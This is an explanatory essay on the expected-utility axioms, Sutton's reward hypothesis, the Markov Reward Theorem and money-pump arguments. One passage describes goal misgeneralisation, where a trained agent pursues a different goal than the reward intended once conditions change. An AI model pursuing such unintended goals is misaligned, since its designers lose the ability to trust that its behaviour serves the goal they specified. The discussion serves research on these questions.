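# Foundations of reward maximisation: the expected-utility axioms and their empirical and biological basis

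## Preferences, utility and reward: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal, the reward. The method assumes that the agent's goal can be expressed as a single number that can be added up over time and averaged over chance. The usual defence of this assumption comes from decision theory, an older field that studies how beliefs and desires bear on choice. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down four conditions on an agent's preferences, now known as the vNM axioms. They proved that any agent who meets these conditions chooses as though maximising the average of some number, called utility. Expected-utility theory holds that agents choose, or ought to choose, the option with the highest average utility.

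### Preferences and lotteries

A preference relation ranks options in pairs. The notation A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, while many economists identify it with the choice itself.

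Suppose an agent has compared every pair in a finite set of options and ranked them from worst to best, possibly with ties but without cycles. We can then number the options so that better ones get higher numbers. These numbers represent only the order, so their averages are meaningless, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. Suppose one pair of options is numbered 2 and 4, and another 0 and 5. An even chance at the first pair averages 3, and an even chance at the second averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 preserves the order of the four options but raises the second average to 5, which is higher than the first.

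Constructing numbers whose averages are meaningful requires more information, which von Neumann and Morgenstern drew from preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. A raffle ticket is a lottery, and so is an operation that succeeds for seven patients in ten. The expression pA + (1−p)B stands for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. A and B may themselves be lotteries, in which case only the overall probabilities matter. For example, a coin flip for a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of a prize is equivalent to a one-in-twenty chance of that prize.

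### The four axioms

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies this axiom, because indifference is a verdict. A lifelong resident of Germany who has simply no view on whether Nebraska would be a better home than Wyoming does not.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A diner who likes soup at least as much as salad, and salad at least as much as bread, must like soup at least as much as bread.
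- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p at which pA + (1−p)C ~ B. Let A be finding $10, B staying as one is and C being dead. Many people protest that no odds would induce them to risk their lives for $10, yet they would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, and crossing roads occasionally kills people.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, never changes how they rank. For any C, and any p strictly between 0 and 1, the agent must rank pA + (1−p)C against pB + (1−p)C just as it ranks A against B. Imagine two coins with the same bias. The first pays an apple on heads, the second a banana, and both pay chocolate on tails. Whoever prefers apples to bananas must prefer to flip the first coin, whatever the bias.

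The fruit and coin examples come from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), which notes that early readers of von Neumann and Morgenstern found independence the hardest axiom to believe. The argument for independence is that the two coins give different prizes only if they land heads, so only the heads prizes should affect the choice. In the 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate the axiom.

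The theorem runs in both directions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a compact statement. If a preference relation on lotteries satisfies the four axioms, there is a function u that gives each outcome ω a number, such that for any lotteries L and M

L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where L(ω) is the probability of ω under L. Conversely, anyone whose preferences fit this formula satisfies all four axioms.

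### Finding a utility by asking

The continuity axiom doubles as a measuring instrument. Consider a traveller who ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam (the cities are those of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A travel agent offers her either Bangkok for certain or a gamble that pays Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. At p = 0.95 she takes the gamble and at p = 0.5 she takes Bangkok. Somewhere between the two she stops caring which she gets, and suppose this happens at p = 3/4. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. Bangkok must then have the same utility as the gamble:

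u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

Her answer about one gamble now determines how she should choose between others she has not yet faced. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.375, and a 40% chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise has 0.4, so she should take the second. If she takes the first, no set of utilities can fit both this choice and her earlier answer, and she has broken at least one of the axioms.

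The choice of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff was arbitrary. If the travel agent had used 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok would have come out at 4, still three quarters of the way up. Any utility function for a given set of preferences can be converted into any other by multiplying it by a positive constant and adding a second constant, just as Celsius can be converted into Fahrenheit. The ratios between gaps stay the same (the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on both scales), but it makes no sense to call one holiday twice as good as another. The numbers also can't be compared between people. Two travellers might give identical answers even though one would love to visit Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives.

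Utility also differs from money. A person may be indifferent between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. If we assign a utility of 0 to nothing and 1 to $100, that person's utility for $40 is 0.5. This caution is rational under the theory, and the shape of the utility function represents it.

### The agent of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the agent faces a long series of choices. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. For a household robot, the observation might be a camera image and a battery reading, the action a movement of the wheels, and the reward 1 for each piece of litter in the bin and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is its rule, possibly a random one, for picking an action given what it has observed so far.

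The agent's target is a sum of rewards in which later ones usually count for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return from a given step as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at that step, r₁ the next one, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies fifteen steps off contributes 0.86 to the sum, and one that lies seventeen steps off contributes 0.84, so the agent does better by being quick. With γ = 0 it cares only about the immediate reward. A discount factor below 1 also keeps the sum finite when the series never ends, provided the rewards have an upper and lower limit. Murphy gives γ a second interpretation, as the probability that the interaction goes on for another step. On that view an agent with γ = 0.95 and ten steps a second plans as if it had about two seconds left.

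The environment is random, and sometimes the policy is too, so the same policy can produce many different runs, or histories. The agent seeks the policy with the highest average return. Murphy observes that this makes reinforcement learning an instance of expected-utility maximisation. A complete history is an outcome, a policy in a given environment yields a lottery over histories, and the return is the utility.

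The correspondence involves two commitments, one about risk and one about time. An agent that maximises average return treats a certain return of 5 and an even chance of 10 or 0 as equally good, so a designer who wants a cautious agent must build that caution into the rewards. As for time, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assigns one number to a whole history, but it doesn't guarantee that the number splits into a discounted sum of Markov rewards, which are rewards that depend only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom for this to hold.

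### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made this working assumption an explicit thesis, the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything we call a goal or a purpose "can be well thought of" as maximising the average total of a "received scalar signal", the reward. Bowling and colleagues trace the wording to Sutton in 2004, while Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, credit the hypothesis to both Sutton and Michael Littman.

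Several words in Sutton's hypothesis need explaining. "Scalar" means a single number, as opposed to separate scores for speed and for safety. "Received" doesn't specify where the number comes from. Bowling and colleagues call a goal subjective if the agent can work out the reward from its own observations, and objective if an outside party, such as the designer, supplies it. "Well thought of" makes the hypothesis a claim about how goals can be described, not about how they arise. A bolder thesis, which David Silver and colleagues published in 2021 as "reward is enough", does concern origins in a sense, since it holds that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. One could accept Sutton's hypothesis and still reject Silver's.

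Murphy notes that whether Sutton's reward hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference relation on lotteries over histories. Under this definition, the hypothesis can cover only goals that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

### From Bernoulli to Sutton

The idea of maximising an average began with gambling. In their letters of 1654, Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat discussed the expected value of a game, which Pascal measured in money. Nicolas Bernoulli found a game that shows a problem with maximising expected money. A coin is thrown until it lands heads, and the game pays $2 if that happens on the first throw, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on without end. Each possibility adds $1 to the average, so the average is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. Daniel Bernoulli, in 1738,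 and Gabriel Cramer independently proposed that people should maximise expected utility instead, since an extra dollar means less to someone who already has many. Neither could derive this rule from more basic principles. Frank Ramsey sketched a derivation in 1926, with axioms that would imply both an agent's utilities and the agent's degrees of belief, but he gave no full proof. Von Neumann and Morgenstern supplied a theorem for lotteries with known probabilities in 1944, and in 1954 Leonard Savage proved one in which the probabilities are also derived from the agent's preferences. Half a century after Savage, Sutton's hypothesis applied the scheme to sums of reward.

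The meaning of "utility" has changed over time. Early utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham used it for a real quantity, pleasure. Savage presented it as a convenient way to represent preferences, without claiming that it corresponds to anything in a person's head. Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, calls the first kind of view realist and the second constructivist. The difference affects what it means to say that an agent maximises utility.

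### Rule, description or mechanism

The sentence "the agent maximises utility" may state a rule that the agent ought to follow. The case for such a rule rests mostly on arguments about how compelling each axiom is on reflection, what happens to people who break it, and whether breaking it ever looks sensible. Someone with circular preferences, for example, will pay to trade round the circle and end up with the same goods and less money. Experiments in which people violate an axiom do not refute the rule, just as mistakes in long division do not refute arithmetic, but a defender should be troubled if careful people stand by their violations after someone has explained them. For a constructivist, the rule is only to have preferences that obey the axioms. A realist can tell people to weight the strength of their desires by their degrees of belief and pick the option with the highest total, but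 must then explain why they should maximise this weighted average. Thoma adds that expected utility could be the right standard for judging a decision and still a bad procedure for making one, if people who try to calculate it do worse than people who use rules of thumb.

On another reading, the sentence describes choices. Classical economists often use the theory this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The description is true if the choices fit some utility function, whether or not anyone calculates anything. Choice experiments with people or animals can test this directly, and the axioms make the tests powerful because a clear violation rules out every utility function at once. But a theorist can explain away a violation by redescribing the outcomes. If someone prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c, the theorist can remove the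 cycle by treating "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" as different outcomes. Unless the experimenter settles beforehand what counts as the same outcome, the description fits any choices and predicts nothing. Completeness is hard to test for a similar reason, since a subject who has to choose will always choose something, whether or not they have a preference.

The third possibility is a mechanism inside the agent that computes a quantity for each option and compares these quantities. Choices alone cannot establish that such a mechanism exists. The vNM theorem shows that an agent who obeys the axioms *can* be represented as an expected-utility maximiser, but, as Thoma points out, the same agent can also be represented in other ways. Nor do violations of the axioms rule the mechanism out. An agent might compare options on a single internal scale but read the scale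 with so much noise that it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. The relevant evidence comes from recording neurons in an animal's brain or inspecting a program.

The answer varies even among reinforcement-learning programs. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent estimates the future return of each action and, when it is not exploring, takes the action with the highest estimate, so the mechanism reading is close to literally true. Other methods adjust the policy directly, and the finished agent may act without estimating returns. Levine notes that an agent trained on a reward often does not make that reward its own goal, especially when it has to act in conditions unlike those of its training. For such an agent, "maximises reward" describes the training procedure better than the agent's later behaviour.

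## The case that any consistent goal can be written as reward

Defenders of the reward hypothesis treat a goal as a ranking of histories and of lotteries over them. If the ranking obeys the vNM axioms and a further condition about time, we can represent it as an expected sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues connect the argument to the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If McCarthy is right and every goal is equivalent to a reward, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build an intelligent machine.

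Bowling and colleagues define goals without reference to any environment. The goal determines which histories are desirable, and the environment limits which of them the agent can bring about. They object to defining a goal as a list of correct actions because the agent would then need intelligence for little except carrying out the list.

### Why the axioms yield a utility

The usual proof of the vNM theorem builds the utility function from the agent's indifferences. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, gives a version for a finite set of outcomes, which runs roughly as follows.

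1. Completeness and transitivity guarantee a best outcome, B, and a worst outcome, W. If the agent is indifferent between these, it is indifferent between all outcomes, and every utility can be 0. Otherwise B ≻ W.
2. Let M(p) be the lottery that yields B with probability p and W otherwise. If q is larger than p, the agent prefers M(q) to M(p). The two lotteries differ only in a slice of probability of size q − p, which goes to B in M(q) and to W in M(p). Under independence, the part they share makes no difference.
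3. By continuity, each outcome x has a probability p at which x ~ M(p). There can be only one such p, because a higher chance of B is always better. This probability is u(x), so u(B) = 1 and u(W) = 0.
4. Take any lottery L and replace each outcome x in it with M(u(x)). Independence implies that the agent doesn't mind the replacement. The only prizes left are B and W, and the total probability of B is Σ L(x)u(x), which is the expected utility of L.
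5. Every lottery is therefore equivalent to some chance of B, with W otherwise. The agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance, and this is the one with the higher expected utility.

The traveller who ranked Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam had a utility of 3/4 for Bangkok, so she is as happy with Bangkok as with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam. Suppose a lottery gives her a 30% chance of Cardiff, a 40% chance of Bangkok and a 30% chance of Amsterdam. Replacing Bangkok with that equally good gamble adds 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 to her chance of Cardiff. The whole lottery is therefore equivalent to a 60% chance of Cardiff and a 40% chance of Amsterdam.

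Histories can be of any length, so there may be no best or worst one. In that case, the proof needs a small change. We choose any two histories where the agent prefers one to the other, and set the utility of the preferred one to 1 and the other to 0. Suppose the agent prefers a third history to both. If it is indifferent between getting the history at 1 for certain and a gamble with equal chances of the third history and the history at 0, the third history has a utility of 2.

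The proof also explains why two utility functions for the same preferences can differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Mathematicians call such a utility "unique up to positive affine transformation". Suppose that a second function v also represents the agent's preferences. Since x ~ M(u(x)), v must satisfy

v(x) = u(x)v(B) + (1 − u(x))v(W) = [v(B) − v(W)]u(x) + v(W).

So v is u multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Squaring the traveller's utilities, for example, would keep the three cities in order but lower Bangkok's utility to 0.5625. That would rank Bangkok below a 60% chance of Cardiff, even though she prefers Bangkok to that gamble.

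Li also wrote the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step, but the continuity axiom in this version is too strong. It requires that whenever p ≿ q ≿ r and p ≻ r, some mixture of p and r is strictly better than q. If q is p, some mixture of p and r would have to be strictly better than p, which independence rules out. Only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies Li's axioms, so the verified theorem covers almost none of the agents that von Neumann and Morgenstern meant to describe. Requiring q to lie strictly between p and r fixes this.

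### A separate reward for every history

The vNM theorem assigns a utility to each complete history, while a reinforcement learner needs a reward at each step. There is an easy way to get from one to the other. Call one step of experience, an observation and the action taken on it, a transition. If the agent has lived through history h and then experiences transition t, pay it the change in utility:

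r(t;h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is h followed by t. Over a whole history the intermediate terms cancel. After three steps the total is

[u(t₁) − u(ε)] + [u(t₁·t₂) − u(t₁)] + [u(t₁·t₂·t₃) − u(t₁·t₂)] = u(t₁·t₂·t₃) − u(ε),

where ε is the empty history, whose utility we can set at 0. The sum of the rewards equals the utility of the history, so an agent that maximises the expected sum also maximises expected utility. Bowling and colleagues conclude that the four vNM axioms alone make the reward hypothesis true, but trivially so.

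However, the reward r(t;h) may depend on everything that has happened so far. It is the utility function divided into increments, one for each transition. With ten possible transitions there are 10²⁰ histories of twenty steps, and the four axioms allow a different reward at the end of each. Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the history. Whoever issues the reward would also need to remember the whole history.

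An agent learns by applying past experience to new situations, but if reward can depend on the agent's whole history, that experience may not help it predict future reward. Pitis (2019) argues in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that learning would be impossible without strong assumptions about the structure of preferences. The useful version of the reward hypothesis therefore concerns Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition.

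### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues add one axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It relies on the fact that preferences between lotteries can express how much better one thing is than another. Suppose an agent prefers A to B exactly as much as it prefers C to D. In utilities, u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). Moving the negative terms across and halving both sides gives ½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C), which means that the agent is indifferent between two coin flips:

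½A + ½D ~ ½B + ½C.

With unequal weights, the same device can express the claim that A beats B by, say, half as much as C beats D.

Now let t·A be the lottery in which transition t happens first and A follows. The axiom requires that each transition t have a number γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that for all lotteries A and B over histories

1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A.

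In terms of utility this amounts to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step, but it can't reverse their order.

Suppose a concert has a utility of 10 and washing-up has a utility of 0. A bus ride has a reward of −1 and multiplies the utility of whatever follows by γ = 0.5. After a bus ride, the concert is worth −1 + 5 = 4 and the washing-up is worth −1, so the gap between them halves from 10 to 5. The axiom compares two gambles with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The first offers the bus and then the concert with probability 2/3, and otherwise the washing-up at once. The second offers the bus and then the washing-up with probability 2/3, and otherwise the concert at once. Both have an expected utility of 8/3. If γ were 1, both weights would be 1/2, and the agent would not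 care which outcome the bus ride delayed, since each gamble would give it an even chance of the ride.

Bowling and colleagues' Markov Reward Theorem states that a preference relation satisfies the four vNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount function γ such that expected utility represents the preferences, u(ε) = 0, and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

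for every transition t and history h. The main part of the proof is short. Take the vNM utility, set u(ε) = 0, and define r(t) as the utility of the one-step history t. Apply the fifth axiom with A = h and B = ε, then multiply through by 1 + γ(t). The result is u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), and since u(ε) is 0 this is the equation in the theorem. Applying it repeatedly to a three-step history gives

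u(t₁·t₂·t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃).

When γ is the same for every transition, this is the ordinary discounted return. Bowling and colleagues published the theorem with a conventional proof in 2023, and a later revision of their paper links to a version in Lean 4.

In the theorem, the discount factor γ comes from the agent's preferences, whereas in practice an engineer usually picks it. An agent that doesn't mind delay has γ = 1 throughout, and a transition with γ = 0 ends an episode, since nothing after it counts. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the reward r and γ from preferences over histories of at most two steps. If drinking one coffee has a utility of 1 and drinking two has a utility of 1.8, then γ for that step is 1.8/1 − 1 = 0.8.

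Rewards can be transformed in fewer ways than utilities without changing the preferences they represent. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant preserves the preferences, but adding a constant to each reward does not, because longer histories would include the constant more times.

For interactions that never end, the theorem needs a rule for comparing policies. Bowling and colleagues count policy A as at least as good as policy B if, from some history length onwards, the agent weakly prefers the lottery over histories that A produces to the one that B produces. This lets them cover an agent that maximises its average reward per step, even though its total reward may grow without limit.

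### Earlier versions of the theorem

In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans gave the first axioms for adding up discounted utility over time. He and most of his successors left chance out of their models. Pitis proposed seven axioms for reinforcement learning, which govern preferences between "prospects", each a starting state together with a policy for acting from there. He avoided ranking trajectories alone because it is unclear whether one that risked a disaster and escaped it should be judged by what happened or by what could have happened.

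Four of his axioms are a version of the vNM conditions. The other three require that an agent ignore what a policy would do in situations that never arise, that it not change its ranking of plans once it has taken the action they begin with, and that the distant future matter less and less. From the seven he derived

U(s, aΠ) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) E[U(s′, Π)],

where aΠ means taking action a and then following policy Π, and s′ is the next state. The form is nearly the same as in the later theorem, but Γ, the discount, can be greater than 1 at some steps, provided that discounting wins in the long run.

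Pitis argues against a fixed discount factor with the example of an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards chosen to match the utilities of the low path and four routes with jumps imply utilities of −30 for staying on the high path and −20 for staying on the middle one, which wrongly ranks the middle path above the high path. Pitis shows that this reversal occurs for every fixed discount factor below 1.

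Pitis also proved that a reward function with a fixed discount factor can partly represent such preferences. If the preferences satisfy his axioms and have an optimal policy, then for any fixed γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives the correct values to the optimal policy and to every one-step departure from it. That reward function may rank other policies wrongly, which would be harmless if agents always found the optimal policy. Pitis suspects that for general goals no agent ever will, and an agent that earns more reward may then do worse by the preferences the reward was meant to represent.

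*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) adds only one axiom, memorylessness, to the original four. It requires that for any trajectory τ, and any lotteries L and M that could follow it, τ·L ≿ τ·M if and only if L ≿ M. What has already happened does not affect how the agent ranks what might come next. The resulting utility of a transition t followed by a trajectory τ is u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), where m(t) can be any positive number. An agent's goal can then be specified with two numbers per transition, r(t) and m(t), instead of one number per trajectory.

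They showed that a plain sum of rewards, with m = 1 throughout, requires a stronger axiom, additivity. One consequence is that an agent can improve each part of a trajectory separately. Bowling and colleagues later showed that temporal γ-indifference amounts to memorylessness if γ can be any positive number. Their own axiom limits γ to at most 1 and also allows γ = 0, so that episodes can end.

### An agent that wants exactly one coffee

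Consider an agent that wants exactly one coffee. It ranks one cup above none and one cup above two. The ranking is compatible with all four vNM axioms, since we can give no cups a utility of 0, one cup 1, two cups 0 and three cups −1, and rank lotteries by their averages. Let c be the transition in which the agent drinks a cup, and suppose that the reward depends on nothing else. One cup beats none, so r(c) = u(c) > 0. The equation in the Markov Reward Theorem then fixes the utility of two cups:

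u(c·c) = r(c) + γ(c)u(c) = (1 + γ(c))r(c) ≥ r(c) = u(c).

Two cups are at least as good as one for any values of r and γ, so no Markov reward on cups expresses this goal. The closest option is γ(c) = 0, which makes the agent indifferent to everything after its first cup, including a second. Allowing γ(c) to exceed 1 only makes the second cup more attractive. Only a negative γ(c) would make a second cup worse than stopping at one. Setting γ(c) = −1 gives two cups a utility of 0, but three cups then have a utility of 1 − 0 = 1, the same as one.

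The goal violates memorylessness because the agent prefers coffee to no coffee until it has had one cup, and then its preference reverses. The history-dependent reward can represent this by giving +1 for the first cup and −1 for each later one, but the agent can't tell from the cup alone which reward applies.

Recording the number of cups so far as part of each transition fixes this. A cup drunk when the count is 0 earns +1, a cup drunk at any higher count earns −1, and γ is 1. The totals for no cups, one, two and three are 0, 1, 0 and −1, as required. The reward is now Markov because the latest transition contains the count. The reward also assigns values to impossible sequences, such as a second cup without a first, but no policy produces them.

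Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest this kind of repair in general terms, and Pitis gives a specific method. It treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same place and leave the agent with the same ranking of everything it might do next. For the coffee drinker, this takes one bit of memory to record whether it has had a cup yet. For other goals, the number of states can be infinite even when the environment has only a few. In the extreme case, the state is the entire history, and the "Markov" reward is the same as the history-dependent reward r(t;h).

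The claim that any consistent goal can be written as Markov reward is safe but nearly trivial if the state may contain anything at all. It is informative to the extent that the goals we care about need only a short summary of the past. Bowling and colleagues do not try to determine how many do. Some goals, such as those that impose hard constraints or rank one objective strictly above another, also cannot be written this way for reasons that have little to do with memory.

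In the coffee example, the agent itself must see or remember the count if the goal is subjective, whereas a designer can keep the count and send the agent a number if the goal is objective. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to objective goals by applying the five axioms to the designer's observations, which may include things the agent never sees. The designer multiplies each reward by the discounts accumulated so far before sending it. The goal can then be written as reward, but the agent may not be able to act on it. An agent with no memory of its first coffee would receive +1 for one cup and −1 for an identical cup later, and could not tell from what it sees when to stop.

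### The counterexamples of Abel and colleagues

Abel and colleagues had already published two counterexamples to the idea that Markov reward can express every task. In their setup, a designer has a task in mind and a learner maximises whatever reward the designer provides. The designer may specify the task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. For each format, Abel and colleagues proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. David Abel and Will Dabney worked on both this paper and the later theorem.

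One counterexample has two states and two actions, but Bob stays in the left-hand state whatever he does. Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 on the left and action 1 on the right. No reward can make this policy better than the one that takes action 2 in both states, because Bob's experience is the same under either. Bowling and colleagues point out that the example does not violate their five axioms. It violates an assumption behind their theorem, that a preference between policies must be based on the histories the policies produce. Pitis's axiom about situations that never arise also excludes it. The example does little harm to the reward hypothesis, since the difference Alice asks for could never affect what happens.

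In the other, more serious counterexample, a robot passes through two rooms and should leave the light on in exactly one. Two policies are acceptable: on then off, and off then on. If both are optimal, "on" and "off" must each be optimal in each room. With Markov reward, any combination of optimal actions is optimal, so leaving both lights on and leaving both off must also be optimal, which Abel and colleagues call entailment.

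This goal breaks the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, which forbids a first step from reversing the ranking of what follows. After a lit first room the robot should prefer a dark second room, and after a dark first room it should prefer a lit one. Adding the state of the first light to the robot's observations in the second room fixes this, just as adding the count did for coffee. Abel and colleagues' task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is, cannot be written as reward when the state is only a position, but it can if the state also includes the previous move.

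How often reward fails to express a task also depends on what we mean by expressing it. Suppose Alice accepts every policy in the two rooms except the one that leaves both lights off. She can't use rewards to make all three acceptable policies equally good without making the fourth just as good. But if a lit room earns 1 and a dark room 0, the acceptable policies score 2, 1 and 1, and the bad one scores 0. This reward separates the acceptable policies from the bad one, but it also ranks two lit rooms above one, which Alice never did.

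Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by writing an algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies within a set became less alike. Random sets of policies are a poor sample of people's goals, so the experiment shows only that such failures also occur outside hand-made examples.

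A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Alice may therefore need to know exactly which environment Bob will be in before she can write his reward. Bowling and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking histories before any environment is specified. If Alice's ranking satisfies their five axioms, the same reward function works in every environment.

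### From a representation to a motive

Like the vNM theorem, the Markov Reward Theorem proves only that a representation exists, not that the agent computes the reward or wants it. Some rewards of this kind are very easy to construct. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, we can assign a reward of +1 to the action the policy prescribes and −1 to any other. The policy is then optimal. By this standard, a street lamp that comes on at dusk maximises a reward for doing so, but we wouldn't explain its behaviour that way.

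The axioms require not just a single optimal policy but a ranking of every alternative, including those the agent would never choose. Much of this ranking never shows in behaviour. Pitis notes that an agent inside an environment only chooses between prospects that start from the same state, so its actions can't reveal how it would compare prospects that start from different states. Levine adds that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goal and world model. An agent that walks away from a café may dislike coffee or believe the café is shut.

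Training an agent on a reward does not settle which goal it learns, either. Suppose a robot earns reward for putting litter in a bin, and all the litter in its training building lies near the windows. The robot might learn to seek out litter, or to patrol windows and pick up what is there, and both behaviours would earn the same reward until someone moved the robot to another building. Levine cites Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* and experiments by Langosco and colleagues on agents that pursue the wrong goal once conditions change. Levine considers a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training an important advance.

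## The case that a rational agent need not obey the axioms

The Markov Reward Theorem applies only to agents whose preferences satisfy the vNM axioms and a fifth axiom about time. Someone can accept the theorem and still deny that a rational agent must have such preferences. Defenders of the axioms usually answer with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent strictly worse off than if it had refused them all. The agent takes each trade willingly and knows in advance which offers are coming, so the loss seems to come from a defect in its preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) builds money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump.

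Money-pump arguments are not theorems. For about fifteen years, writers on AI safety had cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility will sometimes choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) found that none of the theorems they cited proves this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't concern exploitation. Dutch book arguments, in which a person with inconsistent probabilities accepts bets that guarantee a loss, constrain beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. A money pump therefore needs extra premises about how a rational agent chooses, and critics can reject those premises.

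### Transitivity

In Gustafsson's example, set in 1955, a candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 and could swap it for an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. When two salaries are close, he goes by prestige, so he prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. But the $1,000 difference between full and assistant matters more to him than prestige, so he prefers assistant to full. The dean charges $20 a swap. The candidate pays to move from full to assistant, then to associate, and then back to full, which leaves him with his original offer and $60 less.

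A candidate who looks ahead can avoid this. He knows that if he reaches the associate post he will pay to return to the full professorship, so the second swap would end with him back where he started and $60 poorer. He prefers to stop at the assistant post, for which he has paid $20.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean makes up to three offers and stops as soon as the candidate accepts one.

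1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Swap it for the associate professorship, free of charge.
3. Swap it for the assistant professorship, free of charge.

If he refuses all three offers, he keeps the full professorship without paying. But he can foresee that he would accept the third, so at the second his real choice would be between associate and assistant, and he would take associate. At the first, his real choice is therefore between associate and full less $20. If he prefers the full professorship by more than $20, his foresight now leads him to pay for a post he already had. Because he accepts the first offer, the argument also avoids a weakness of earlier pumps, which required him to go on trusting his own judgement after a mistake.

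Few people will ever meet such a dean. Gustafsson replies that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on their situation, and that the argument isn't meant to show that cyclic preferences are costly in practice. On this view, the loss is a symptom of the person's irrationality. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, discusses the longstanding objection that someone may escape exploitation and remain just as irrational. He argues that a newer version of the pump, which doesn't need a sequence of trades over time, is open to similar objections.

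The candidate might also say that a full professorship he has paid for is a different outcome from the same post when he could have had it free. Some redescriptions of this kind are reasonable. Suppose a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. The cycle disappears if he minds staying at home only when the alternative is mountaineering, because then it would be cowardly. Gustafsson accepts this redescription, since it is rational to care about cowardice. He treats two outcomes as the same only if rationality requires indifference between them, and he thinks rationality requires indifference between the professorship with and without the missed opportunity. However, this rule depends on a judgement about what it is rational to care about, which the axioms do not supply.

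*A simple toy coherence theorem* limits redescription in another way, by giving value only to the state at a final time. Suppose an agent can reach either of two prize rooms from either of two doors, and it goes to room A from the front door and room B from the side door. No strict ranking of the rooms makes both choices optimal, but some ranking of the final states does if those states also record which door the agent used.

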